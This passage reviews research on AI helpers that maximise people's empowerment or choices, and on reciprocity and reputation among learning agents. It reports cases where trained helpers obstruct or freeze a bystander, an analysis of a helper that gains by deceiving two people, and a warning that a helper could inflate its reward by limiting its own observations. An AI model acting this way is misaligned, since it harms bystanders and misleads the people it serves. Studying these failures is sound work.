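Franzmeyer and colleagues later ran the published AvE code on their door and dead-end grids, with horizons from 1 to 12 steps. The AvE helper opened the door only at horizons of 2 to 5 and left the corridor clear only at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both grids. At a horizon of 10, the setting in the original code, it failed in both. Their own helper, by contrast, needed a long horizon.

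They suspect that the variance includes movement by both agents, in which case the helper could raise its reward by keeping its own options open. Their own method avoids this problem by conditioning on the helper's actions. The developers of a competing method ran the test and changed only the horizon from the recommended settings, so more tuning might have improved the results. But a designer who doesn't know the task can't tune the horizon for it.

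### Learning about control from experience

A helper that works with a person in a kitchen can't rewind the kitchen to see what would have happened if the person had turned left. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the simulator with a measure that the helper can learn from experience. They call it effective empowerment:

E = Σ γᵗ · I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

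where aₜ is the person's action at step t, and s⁺ is a state a random number of steps later, with nearer steps more likely. The calculation uses the person's actual behaviour instead of the best possible way of choosing actions.

The estimate comes from two scores, both produced by networks that learn to distinguish the states that followed a given situation from states drawn from elsewhere in the data. Only one of the scores takes the person's action into account. The helper's reward is the difference between them, which measures how much the action changed the likelihood of what followed. Suppose a person who has just stepped left will be in the pantry ten steps later with probability 0.6, compared with 0.2 on average. If they step left and end up in the pantry, the reward is log₂(0.6/0.2) = log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the probability is the same whatever the person does, the reward is 0.

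The helper then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to bring about situations where this reward is high. It needs to look ahead to do this well, since a version that considered only its immediate reward did far worse in a test on the block-moving grid.

Because effective empowerment is measured from a person's actual behaviour, it can't exceed the entropy of their actions. Someone who always takes the left exit has an effective empowerment of zero, however many other exits are open. A helper could therefore mistake a determined person for a powerless one, which was also a problem with entropic choice.

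Myers and colleagues give a theorem that connects their measure to the person's success. It assumes a Boltzmann person, who picks better actions more often, with β as the strength of that preference. For a sufficiently long horizon, it states that

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

where e is about 2.718 and J is the person's average reward over all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. If β is 5 and the effective empowerment is 0.5 nats, the average reward must be at least 0.38.

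In the proof, the direct effects of any one action fade over a long horizon, so the action is informative about the distant future only because it reveals the person's goal. A Boltzmann person's actions reveal their goal only if some actions serve it better than others. Otherwise, the person would act at random. High empowerment therefore implies that the person's choices are helping them achieve their goal.

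The theorem holds only if the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all the states. Real people's wishes are not, and Myers and colleagues note that other distributions would need a correction term. Every state must also remain reachable, which rules out permanent mistakes unless the environment resets. The horizon must be "sufficiently" long, but they give no figure. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

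Even if all the conditions hold, the theorem only sets a minimum for the average reward. A helper that raises this minimum from 0.24 to 0.38 may leave the actual average unchanged or lower it, as long as the average stays above 0.38. The average is also taken over goals, so a helper may do badly for the one goal its user has.

The tests began with the block-moving grid from *AvE*. With two blocks, the older method learned faster and both reached about the same reward. With five to ten blocks, the new helper did much better, and AvE did worse than a helper that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, in which the "person" was a program trained to imitate human players. These are the average rewards in three kitchens:

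| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment was best in every kitchen. The result is weaker evidence against inference in general, because the inference method tested was no better than random in two kitchens and much worse in the third. A stronger method might have closed the gap.

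In one game in the ring-shaped kitchen, the helper waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although it might have been quicker to first finish a second pot that was already nearly full. The helper was rewarded for increasing the effect of its partner's actions, so it continued what the partner had started.

The method needs no simulator, but the helper must observe the person's actions and learn by trial and error while working with them. Myers and colleagues also assume that the helper and the person see the same state. They warn that a helper able to limit its own observations might increase its reward without helping. They did not test the method with people.

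### Completing the predictable part of a program

Programming assistants based on language models often suggest a long block of code that starts well and then solves the wrong problem. A programmer who accepts it then has to repair it. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained an assistant to stop before the programmer's next decision.

The Empower method needs only a collection of finished programs. It cuts each program at a random place and has a language model estimate how likely the actual continuation is, one token (a short piece of text) at a time. It keeps the longest stretch from the start of that continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to write that stretch and then stop. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60. The running product is 0.99, 0.97, 0.92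 and then 0.55. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

An action's entropy limits its effective empowerment, because the action can't carry more information about the future than its own entropy. A programmer who types something entirely predictable therefore has little influence over what the program becomes, and Ellis and colleagues conclude that the assistant should type it for them. But unpredictable text doesn't always have high empowerment. A variable name can be hard to guess and make no difference to the program, yet the assistant would stop there as if the programmer faced an important decision.

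Empower is also much simpler than the earlier helpers, because it doesn't plan ahead or estimate how much control the programmer will have after accepting a suggestion. It assumes that programmers will reach the important decisions sooner if they are spared the routine typing.

Language models played the part of the programmer in the first tests, and also wrote the programs used for training. The simulated programmers attempted 554 competition problems, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and adding up to ten tokens of their own at a time. The rivals were unmodified assistants, some with a cap on the length of their suggestions, and assistants trained on stretches of fixed or random length. The table gives the share of problems solved with Empower and with the best rival:

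| Assistant | Programmer simulated by Gemma-3-27B | Programmer simulated by Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% against 7.0% | 28.2% against 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% against 10.1% | 21.8% against 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% against 10.1% | 24.9% against 17.4% |

Empower was ahead in all six comparisons, although the two-point lead could be due to chance. The baselines do not include a simulated programmer working alone, so the results show that Empower was better than the other assistants, but not that it was better than no assistant. This comparison matters because a poor assistant could easily do harm by suggesting faulty code that the programmer accepts.

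In the user study, 18 participants each worked on one of two short Python problems. They spent 25 minutes on it without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, and the other was the unmodified model with suggestions capped at 20 tokens.

Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more (p = 0.015 on a one-sided test, which would be about 0.03 on a two-sided one). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, a result that chance could easily explain. The logs from the editor gave these averages:

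| | Empower | Capped model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Ellis and colleagues emphasise the Empower assistant's higher acceptance rate and smaller number of deletions. But because it made fewer suggestions, participants accepted only about 17 from it, compared with about 21 from the other assistant. Its suggestions were also about half as long. If the suggestions they accepted were of average length, participants deleted a larger share of the Empower assistant's text, 22% against 16%. They clearly preferred an assistant that interrupted them less, but Ellis and colleagues don't report whether they solved more of the problem with it.

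The threshold also changed between the two experiments. The simulated programmers worked with an assistant trained on stretches with a probability of at least 0.8. The study with people used a threshold of 0.0625, because participants in a pilot preferred that version. An assistant trained with this lower threshold completes much more than the obvious, so the preference for it only weakly supports the idea that a helper should stop at the first real decision.

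### Inferring the goal instead

The main alternative to these helpers is one that works out what the person wants and helps with that. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants by looking for the reward that best explains their behaviour. Researchers often describe the helper's problem as an assistance game, in which a person and a robot work for the same reward but only the person knows what it is. The robot tries to increase the reward while learning about it from what the person does.

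A person's behaviour contains information about their goal, and a helper that only preserves options makes little use of it. If someone has taken three steps towards the kitchen, opening the kitchen door is more useful than opening every other door in the house. In the grid experiments in *AvE*, when the true goal was one of two candidates, the helper that inferred the goal freed a person in the centre in 2.57 steps on average, compared with 4.80 for the empowerment helper.

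Inferring a person's goal can also help when that goal reduces their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them with fewer places to go on holiday. A helper that maximised the couple's empowerment might try to stop them from having the child. The copilot that would not land had the same fault. A helper that had inferred the goal would accept these losses.

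Proponents of empowerment reply that inferring a person's goal is difficult and that mistakes can be harmful. Du and colleagues point out that people don't always behave as the helper's model predicts, and that their goal may not be among the candidates. People may also not know their own goals, or may change them. Franzmeyer and colleagues describe a circular problem when the person depends on the helper. Inverse reinforcement learning needs examples of the person acting well, but the person can't demonstrate how to walk through a door that the helper hasn't yet learned to open.

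Which method is better therefore depends on how likely the helper is to be wrong and how many steps a mistake wastes. In the grid with the person in the centre, inference saves about two steps if the true goal is one of the two candidates. If it isn't, and each failure takes the full 1,000 steps, inference loses about 450 steps on average. Even a 0.5% chance that the true goal is not among the candidates cancels the advantage. If the person can call the helper off and a failure takes only 20 steps, inference remains the better choice until that chance reaches about 27%.

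Empowerment helpers also rely on assumptions about the person. A designer has to choose a horizon and decide which differences between states matter, and effective empowerment depends on how the person already behaves. The programming assistant relies even more directly on inference, since it is instructed to infer what code the programmer wants next. Training with Empower mainly affects how much it writes before it stops.

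A helper could also combine empowerment with goal inference. The theorem of Myers and colleagues applies to a helper that considers all goals equally likely, which is a reasonable starting point for one that knows nothing about its user. As evidence about the goal accumulates, that assumption becomes less accurate and inference becomes more useful. Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid that switches to empowerment when inference has gone wrong. If the person is stuck beside a block that the helper has put on the goal, the switch would make the helper move it. They left the design of such a helper, including how it would recognise that its inference had failed, to future work.

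## When helping one agent reduces another's choices

The helpers described so far are rewarded only for one agent's choices or empowerment. This suited the tag game of Franzmeyer and colleagues, where the other agents were adversaries, but the same helpers could have gained just as much by obstructing a harmless bystander. Such helpers might work in homes and hospitals, where there are many bystanders.

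### A hallway with a box in it

In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how helping one agent affects another in a set of grid worlds called Disempower-Grid. Each grid contains a leader (whom they call the user), a bystander and a helper. The leader and the bystander each earn 1 point for reaching a goal. In two of the four example grids, they must touch a key first. They don't compete, since neither's reward depends on the other's and both can stand on the goal square at once. But they can't move boxes or walk through each other, and the leader starts trapped in a corner.

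The helper can move boxes but doesn't know either goal. Yang and colleagues first trained the leader and the bystander alongside a helper that acted at random. They then froze both policies and trained the helper to maximise one of four measures of the leader's options: empowerment, the variance substitute from *AvE*, discrete choice or entropic choice. The helper doesn't know the leader's policy either, so it calculates whichever measure it uses as if the leader moved at random.

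They count the bystander as disempowered if the leader's empowerment rises over the helper's training while the bystander's falls. By this measure the bystander lost out in all four example grids, under all four objectives:

| What the helper can do | What it learned to do |
|---|---|
| Push and pull boxes next to it | It pushed a box so that it blocked the bystander's hallway, and never pulled it back |
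| Only push boxes next to it | It helped the leader less, but harmed the bystander about as much |
| Move any box, without having a body on the grid | It still reduced the bystander's empowerment, although it could not block anyone itself |
| The same, and freeze the bystander for four steps | It froze the bystander more and more often as training went on |

The agreement between the four objectives is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measures are closely related. Two of them, empowerment and entropic choice, would be identical here if no other agent moved.

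In the hallway grid, the leader would have gained just as much if the helper had stepped aside instead of pushing the box, so the helper had no reason to prefer the harmless option. With freezing, harming the bystander probably does help the leader. A leader on an open grid can reach 5 positions in one step, but only 4 if a bystander stands next to it, which lowers its empowerment from 2.32 bits to 2. A helper can avoid losing that 0.32 bits by keeping the bystander away from the leader. Yang and colleagues report that freezing rose together with the leader's empowerment, which fits this explanation, but they don't test it.

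The empowerment-maximising helper disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 versions of the push-and-pull grid, which differed in where the key and the goals were placed. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the helper couldn't push the box into place. The bystander was disempowered even when it and the leader had different goals, so the harm did not come from competition for the same goal.

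The resulting rate of 96% is weak evidence about other environments, because all 110 versions had the same walls, boxes and starting positions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the layouts by hand and that the effect requires a bottleneck.

### Giving the bystander some weight

The obvious remedy is to reward the helper for the sum of the leader's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues expected this not to be enough, but it worked well. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, its empowerment now rose in 52% and did not change significantly in the rest. (Their appendix gives 51 layouts with a rise and 55 without, which fits these percentages only if the two counts are swapped.)

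The bystander also earned more reward, but the leader earned less than with a helper that served only the leader. Yang and colleagues give a significance level for this loss (p < 0.001) but show its size only in a bar chart. In the original layout, both the leader and the bystander still did better than with a helper acting at random, so the leader lost only part of the benefit of being helped. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on whom the helper is meant to serve, and Yang and colleagues doubt that a joint objective counts as effective assistance if that is the leader. A joint objective would also be hard to use with many bystanders, because the helper has to know what actions are open to each of them.

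Their two objectives are special cases of

R = E(leader) + w · E(bystander)

with w = 0 and w = 1. They tested nothing in between, although a smaller weight might be cheaper for the leader. In the hallway, where stepping aside helps the leader as much as pushing the box does, any positive w makes stepping aside the better choice. A very small w might still fail in practice, because the helper estimates empowerment from random simulations and the noise could hide a small difference.

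A negative weight on another agent's choices produces an adversary. Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues (2016), in *Supportive and antagonistic behaviour in distributed computational creativity via coupled empowerment maximisation*, derived helpful and hostile behaviour from the same framework. *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* then used a negative weight for enemies in a dungeon game. When the researchers changed the level, the rules or the enemies' abilities, the enemies found other ways to obstruct the player without any change to their objective. Adversaries, like helpers, therefore seem not to need a new goal for each environment. The helper that froze the bystander behaved much like an adversary, although its weight on the bystander's choices was zero, not negative.

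### Adding up several people's options

A sum is only one way of combining people's options. Suppose a helper has to choose between two actions that affect two people. Option A leaves the first person with 16 reachable states and the second with 1, and option B leaves each with 6. The last column of the table shows how many states the first person would need under option A before the rule preferred it, if the second person still had only 1:

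| Rule | Option A (16 and 1) | Option B (6 and 6) | Prefers | First person's states needed for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of counts | 17 | 12 | A | 12 |
| Sum of square roots | 5 | 4.90 | A | 16 |
| Sum of logarithms, in bits | 4 | 5.17 | B | 37 |
| Minus the sum of reciprocals | −1.06 | −0.33 | B | no number is enough |
| Count of the worst-off person | 1 | 6 | B | no number is enough |

The square root, the logarithm and the negative reciprocal are all concave, so each extra option adds less than the one before. Concavity alone doesn't protect the second person, since the sum of square roots is still higher for A. That protection depends on how quickly the value of extra options falls.

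The joint objective of Yang and colleagues corresponds to the sum of logarithms, because empowerment in a deterministic world is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. For a fixed total number of states, this sum is highest when the agents have equal numbers. But it depends only on the total number of bits, not on how they are divided, so 16 states for one agent and 1 for the other (4 bits and 0) score the same as 4 each (2 bits each).

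The worst-off rule fully protects the second person but gives no weight to anyone else. It ranks counts of 6 and 6 above 1,000 and 5, while the reciprocal rule ranks them the other way round. If one person is locked in a room that the helper can't open, nothing the helper does changes the worst-off person's count, so the helper has no reason to help anybody.

### A measure of human power with built-in fairness

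Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, chose the reciprocal rule, but they apply it to goals instead of states. Their helper neither knows nor guesses what anyone actually wants. For every goal a person might have, it estimates the probability V that the person would achieve it, allowing for mistakes, habits and what the person expects others to do. It then adds up the squares of these probabilities:

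X = Σ V²

The base-2 logarithm of X is the person's power in bits. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, whose four possible outcomes each have probability 1/2, has X = 1.

At each step the helper's reward is

U = −(Σ 1/X)^η

where the sum runs over all the people. In the experiment η was 1.1, and a value above 1 discourages the helper from paying for a period of great power with one of very little. The helper maximises the discounted sum of U over time, but only "softly": it takes better actions more often without always taking the best. Heitzig and Potham want this slack because their measure may miss some important aspect of power, and a helper that pushed the measure to its limit might sacrifice that aspect.

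The formula is designed to meet several requirements. The reward must rise whenever anyone's power rises, it must not depend on which person has which amount, and people whom a decision doesn't affect must not influence it. Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must increase the reward. The helper must also not take away a person's last choice between two options to benefit someone else who already has such a choice. With η = 1 for simplicity, two people with two options each give a total of −1/2 − 1/2 = −1. If one of them loses the choice, the total becomes −1 − 1/X, which is below −1 however large the other person's X becomes.

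This protection covers only a trade against one other person. Three people with two options each give a total of −1.5. If the helper removes one person's choice and gives the other two more than four options each, the total rises above −1.5, so the helper gains. The follow-up paper *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives the general result. If 1/X is raised to a power ξ, the helper cannot gain by removing one person's last choice to give more options to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others who each start with one binary choice. The 2025 paper sets ξ = 1, which protects against a trade with one other person. Protecting against a trade with a million people would require a ξ of about 20, which would bring the measure close to the worst-off rule.

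The follow-up also proves that this is the only form of the total that satisfies a set of axioms. One axiom concerns delay. If every goal becomes less attainable by the same factor, everybody loses the same number of bits, and the ranking of situations must not change. A plain sum of bits also satisfies this axiom, but it fails another, which requires that adding an all-powerful person leave the total unchanged. Heitzig and Potham concede that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

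There is little evidence that the measure works. In the 2025 simulation, a helper shared a small grid with one person, whose way was blocked by a locked door. In all five training runs, the helper fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Because there was only one person, the simulation doesn't test the fairness part of the measure. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical and leaves experiments to a companion paper.

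The measure's aversion to inequality in power doesn't guarantee equal shares. Consider a calculation in which a helper divides money between two people. If each unit buys one more binary choice, the helper splits the money equally. But if power grows with the square of the amount, the helper gives everything to one person. With one unit to divide, giving it all to one person scores −(1/2 + 1) = −1.5, while an equal split leaves each with a quarter of a bit of power and scores −1.68.

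In a more worrying example, the helper can deceive two people who each have one goal and choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each succeeds with probability 3/4. If only one does, the defector succeeds for certain and the cooperator with probability 1/3. If both defect, each succeeds with probability 1/6. When both know what the other will do, one defects and the other cooperates, which gives the helper a reward of −(1 + 9) = −10. If the helper instead convinces each person that the other will defect, both choose to cooperate, since 1/3 is more than 1/6, and the helper's reward rises to about −3.6. The lie makes the outcome fairer, and Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call the lie undesirable. They suggest that a penalty for false beliefs could discourage it.

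### Fairness without seeing rewards

An inequity-averse agent compares its own rewards with those of others. A helper that can't see rewards has to compare people's options instead, and equal options need not bring equal rewards. Under option B both people can reach six places, but if only one of them can reach an apple, the other goes hungry. Every rule in the table still treats them as equal. Someone content to stay in a small room would look deprived, so a helper that tries to equalise options would divert its efforts to them.

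These rules are safer than envy in one respect, because none of them rewards a helper for taking options from one person unless another gains some. The envious agents in the 2018 study destroyed a neighbour's apples with no benefit to themselves.

Comparing options between people also depends on how the designer describes the world. Suppose the helper's map shows the second person's surroundings in finer detail, so that each place becomes 16 places. Option A now gives counts of 16 and 16, and option B gives 6 and 96. The worst-off rule and the reciprocal rule switch from B to A, and the sums of counts and of square roots switch from A to B, although nothing has changed for either person. Only the sum of logarithms, which is neutral about who has the bits, still chooses B, because the finer map adds 4 bits to the second person's total under both options. It is therefore the only rule in the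 table that doesn't require the two people's options to be measured on the same scale.

If a helper counts goals instead of places, a designer still has to decide which goals are possible and how finely to distinguish them. Heitzig and Potham list the choice of goals and the question of who counts as a person among the things that could go wrong. They also suggest giving more weight to goals that people seem likely to have. The helper would then come closer to comparing how well people do, but it would have to infer what they want and risk the errors that measures of choice and empowerment were meant to avoid.

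## Agents that reciprocate, evolve social motives or track reputation

None of the three main motives makes an agent's help depend on how the other agent behaves. A guilty agent keeps cleaning for a free rider, and a choice-maximising helper earns the same reward for opening a door whether or not the leader reciprocates.

The best-known conditional strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and then copies the other player's last move. With the payoffs tabulated earlier (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1), an unconditional cooperator gets nothing from ten rounds against a player who always defects, while the defector gets 40. Tit-for-tat cooperates with that defector only in the first round, so it gets 9 and the defector gets 13. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round and get 30 each.

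Tit-for-tat needs a game in which each move is either "cooperate" or "defect". In Cleanup, agents can only walk, turn and fire beams, so an agent that reciprocates must first work out how cooperative the others have been.

### Matching another agent's niceness

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained one ordinary selfish learner, the innovator, alongside one or more imitators. An imitator keeps its task reward and receives an intrinsic reward of

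−(N(imitator) − N(innovator))²

where N is niceness, a running total of how much an agent's actions have helped or harmed the other, with older actions counting for less. The imitator therefore loses reward both for being less nice than the innovator and for being nicer.

In one version, the researchers wrote the niceness measure by hand. For Cleanup, it counts the steps on which an agent removes waste. For Harvest, it scores each apple an agent eats by how many other apples are nearby. For Coins, a two-player game, it subtracts 1 whenever an agent takes a coin of the other player's colour, which gives the agent 1 point and deducts 2 from the other player. If niceness keeps 0.9 of its value per step, an innovator that took one such coin two steps ago and another just now has a niceness of −1.81. An imitator that has taken none has an intrinsic reward of −3.28, which improves to −0.66 if it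 now takes one of the innovator's coins, so it learns to retaliate without being programmed to.

In the other version, the imitator learns what counts as nice. One network predicts the imitator's future return from the innovator's situation, and a second also takes the innovator's action into account. The difference between the two predictions is the niceness of that action. In Coins, the learned niceness averaged −0.35 for taking the wrong coin and about 0 for everything else. The imitator applies the same networks to its own actions, which makes sense only if both agents have the same actions, observations and payoffs. The imitator needs to see the innovator's situation and actions, but doesn't need to see the innovator's rewards.

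With four imitators, a selfish innovator learned to cooperate in both larger games. In Cleanup, it periodically led several imitators to the river. In Harvest, selfish agents collected their apples on average a tenth of the way through the episode, compared with halfway for an even pace. Groups with imitators also overharvested early in training but then recovered. The hand-written measure worked better than the learned one in Harvest and slightly better in Cleanup.

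To keep the niceness estimates reliable, Eccles and colleagues added a bias towards copying the innovator's actions. Agents with only this bias did no better in Cleanup than selfish ones. An imitator has to respond within the episode so that the innovator can learn that its own behaviour caused the response.

The innovator was always a learner, so these experiments don't show what happens when its behaviour is fixed. If it always defected, the formula suggests that the imitators would stop cleaning, because they match the innovator and not each other, and each would lose intrinsic reward by being nicer than the innovator. One defector could therefore leave the whole group, including itself, without apples.

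Cooperation also depended on the imitators staying. When Eccles and colleagues put several copies of a trained innovator together in Cleanup and let them continue learning, both cleaning and collective return fell quickly. The innovator had learned that cleaning increased its reward when imitators were present, and the copies unlearned this without them.

### Returning the effect on one's own return

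Zhou, Hong and Kao, in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, reward an agent for paying others back in kind. They call such an agent a Reciprocator, and calculate its reward in three steps:

1. **Measure the partner's effect.** Take the return the Reciprocator can expect after the partner's action, and subtract what it could expect on average over the actions the partner usually takes. The same calculation with the roles reversed gives the Reciprocator's effect on the partner.
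2. **Keep a balance.** Add the partner's effect on the Reciprocator and subtract the Reciprocator's effect on the partner.
3. **Pay for settling it.** The intrinsic reward is the balance from the previous step multiplied by the Reciprocator's present effect on the partner.

Suppose the partner's action raises the Reciprocator's expected return from 10 to 12, so the balance is 2. If the Reciprocator then raises the partner's expected return by 1.5, it earns 2 × 1.5 = 3 and the balance falls to 0.5. If it lowers the partner's return by 1.5, it loses 3 and the balance rises to 3.5. With a balance of −2, the same harmful action would earn 3. Subtracting the Reciprocator's own effects from the balance stops it from rewarding or punishing one old act forever.

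Unlike the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, the Reciprocator's reward depends on whether an effect is good or bad for the agent affected. The drawback is that a Reciprocator must observe the full state of the game and every agent's actions and rewards.

Zhou and colleagues tested it in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where steady cooperation scores about −1 and steady defection about −2. One of the opponents was MFOS, a method that learns over many training runs how to steer another agent's learning.

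| Opponent | Ordinary learner's score | Reciprocator's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | −1.98 | −1.03 |
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| MFOS | −1.88 | −1.06 |

MFOS heavily exploited the ordinary learner, scoring −0.65 against it, but scored only −0.98 against the Reciprocator. In Coins, an ordinary learner paired with a Reciprocator shifted towards coins of its own colour without collecting fewer coins overall. Zhou and colleagues did not test the method in Cleanup or Harvest, or with more than two players.

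All these opponents were learning. Against a partner that always defects, the Reciprocator would eventually stop retaliating, because it compares each action with a baseline of what the partner usually does. Once constant defection becomes the baseline, each defection has a measured effect of zero. The baseline comes partly from earlier episodes, so a partner that has just turned to defection would face retaliation for a while. After that, the Reciprocator would have only its task reward to guide it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is enough protection, because a self-interested agent defects too. In Cleanup, the Reciprocator would presumably become another free rider.

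A steady cooperator loses its credit in the same way. In one run, the Reciprocator began to exploit an ordinary learner whose cooperation had become predictable. This harm counted as a debt, the learner began to defect more, and the Reciprocator went back to cooperating, after which the cycle repeated.

### Letting evolution choose the motive

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used evolutionary selection to determine what agents care about, which a person chose in all the methods so far. Each agent has a policy network, which learns in the usual way, and a reward network with only two hidden units. The reward network computes an intrinsic reward from the smoothed recent rewards of all five players. Its weights stay fixed while the agent learns. On a slower timescale, the training program replaces unsuccessful networks with copies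 of successful ones, with small random changes. The reward network could evolve to produce rewards that correspond to guilt, envy, generosity or indifference.

Whether a social motive survives depends on who plays with whom. A free rider in Cleanup earns more than the cooperators in its group, so selection favours selfish reward networks if groups form at random and each agent's success depends on its own score. But a group of cooperators earns far more than a group of defectors, so selection favours cooperators if they play only with each other.

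Wang and colleagues compared random groups with groups sorted by recent cooperativeness. They also tried giving all five players in a random group the same reward network. In that setup, they still selected policies by individual score but selected reward networks by the group's total.

| Reward network | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | random | about 0 in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
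| None | sorted | the same |
| Each agent has its own | random | no better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Each agent has its own | sorted | very high in both |
| One shared by the group | random | as high as with sorted groups |

The shared network did about as well as the hand-designed inequity aversion of 2018. Sharing works because no player can have a more selfish motive than the others in its group, which removes the advantage selfish networks had under random matching.

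The evolved motives differed between the games. In Cleanup, the final networks seemed to do little more than reward an agent when other agents were rewarded. The Harvest networks combined two terms of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a more complex motive that also discourages overharvesting. Like the results with guilt and envy, this suggests that no single fixed social preference suits both games. A designer who uses evolution does not have to choose the weights, but must run it again for each new kind of game.

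The method assumes perfect knowledge of everyone's rewards, and sorting agents by cooperativeness also requires an accurate measure of it. For Harvest, Wang and colleagues measured cooperativeness by how far an agent's return fell below the group average. An agent that harvests greedily but badly would count as a cooperator by that measure.

They report no test with an invading defector. Sorting would protect cooperators by grouping the defector with other defectors, but the shared network does not protect them from a newcomer with a different motive. If agents in Cleanup are simply rewarded whenever others are, they should keep cleaning for a defector, because its apples reward them as much as anyone else's.

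### Reputation among strangers

Imitators and Reciprocators need to meet the same partner repeatedly, but in a large population an agent may never see its partner again. Indirect reciprocity solves this problem through reputation. An agent helps those known to have treated third parties well.

Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, leaves the agents' rewards alone and changes only what they know. In each round, random pairs from a population of 500 play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players see their own reputation and their partner's, which is either good or bad. A central system then updates the reputations according to a social norm. The agents are Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. The table shows the reputation an agent gets under each norm, and what the population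 learned:

| Norm | Defects on a bad partner | Defects on a good partner | Cooperates with a bad partner | Cooperates with a good partner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good | cooperation |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good | cooperation |
| Image Score | bad | bad | good | good | defection |
| Shunning | bad | bad | bad | good | defection |
| All Bad | bad | bad | bad | bad | defection |

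Under both successful norms, an agent keeps its good reputation when it refuses to help a bad partner. Under Image Score, an agent that punishes a defector looks like a defector itself. Under Shunning, an agent that meets a bad partner gets a bad reputation whatever it does, so bad reputations spread.

Cooperation also has a tipping point, which depends on how many agents act on reputation. Suppose the giver of a favour loses 1 and the receiver gains 4, and a share d of the population discriminates, helping good partners and refusing bad ones. Helping a good partner loses 1 now and brings an expected gain of 4d in the next round, so it is worthwhile only if d is above a quarter (ignoring discounting). Below that, agents learn to defect before a good reputation becomes worth having. Chiva Gil found that populations needed fewer discriminators to reach cooperation under Stern Judging than under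 Simple Standing.

The choice of learning algorithm affects whether a population gets that far, which may explain why earlier results were worse. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), Q-learners in a 2021 study did not start cooperating unless the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or an extra bonus. Chiva Gil had more success with variants that adjust the learning rate to how often an agent has tried an action, but these results are preliminary and come from a game with only two actions. Smit and Santos had also found that Stern Judging sustained cooperation, in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (2024).

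A steady defector fares badly in such a population because it gets a bad reputation as soon as it defects on a good partner, and discriminators then refuse to help it without harming their own reputations. This protection weakens if reputations are hard to see. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) models players who see a partner's reputation only with some probability and otherwise treat the partner as good. At a probability of one half, discriminators would help a defector with a bad reputation half the time, and the tipping point in the example above would rise from a quarter of the population to a half.

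Agents also need to agree on who is good. If only some of them know that a refusal to cooperate was justified, the rest will think worse of the agent that refused. Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, found in simulations that limited contact with one artificial agent following a fixed strategy was enough to make a population recognise justified defection. In other work, agents learn how to judge each other. Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use no preset norm, and *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes agents that learn their rules for judging together with their policies.

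Chiva Gil plans to try indirect reciprocity in Cleanup, where it is harder to apply than in a two-player game. An agent in a two-player game can refuse to cooperate with a particular partner, but an agent that cleans the river in Cleanup makes apples grow for everybody and can't withhold them from a free rider. Identifying the free rider therefore helps only if the other agents can act on that knowledge.

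### Paying agents for a good name

Agents in Harvest can punish overharvesters by firing a beam that puts them out of play for a while. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva had ten agents form opinions of those they saw and average these opinions with their neighbours'. An agent's reputation falls if others see it eat one of the last two apples in view or fire at an agent with a good reputation. Firing at an agent with a bad reputation doesn't lower the shooter's own, so the others can punish a persistent overharvester.

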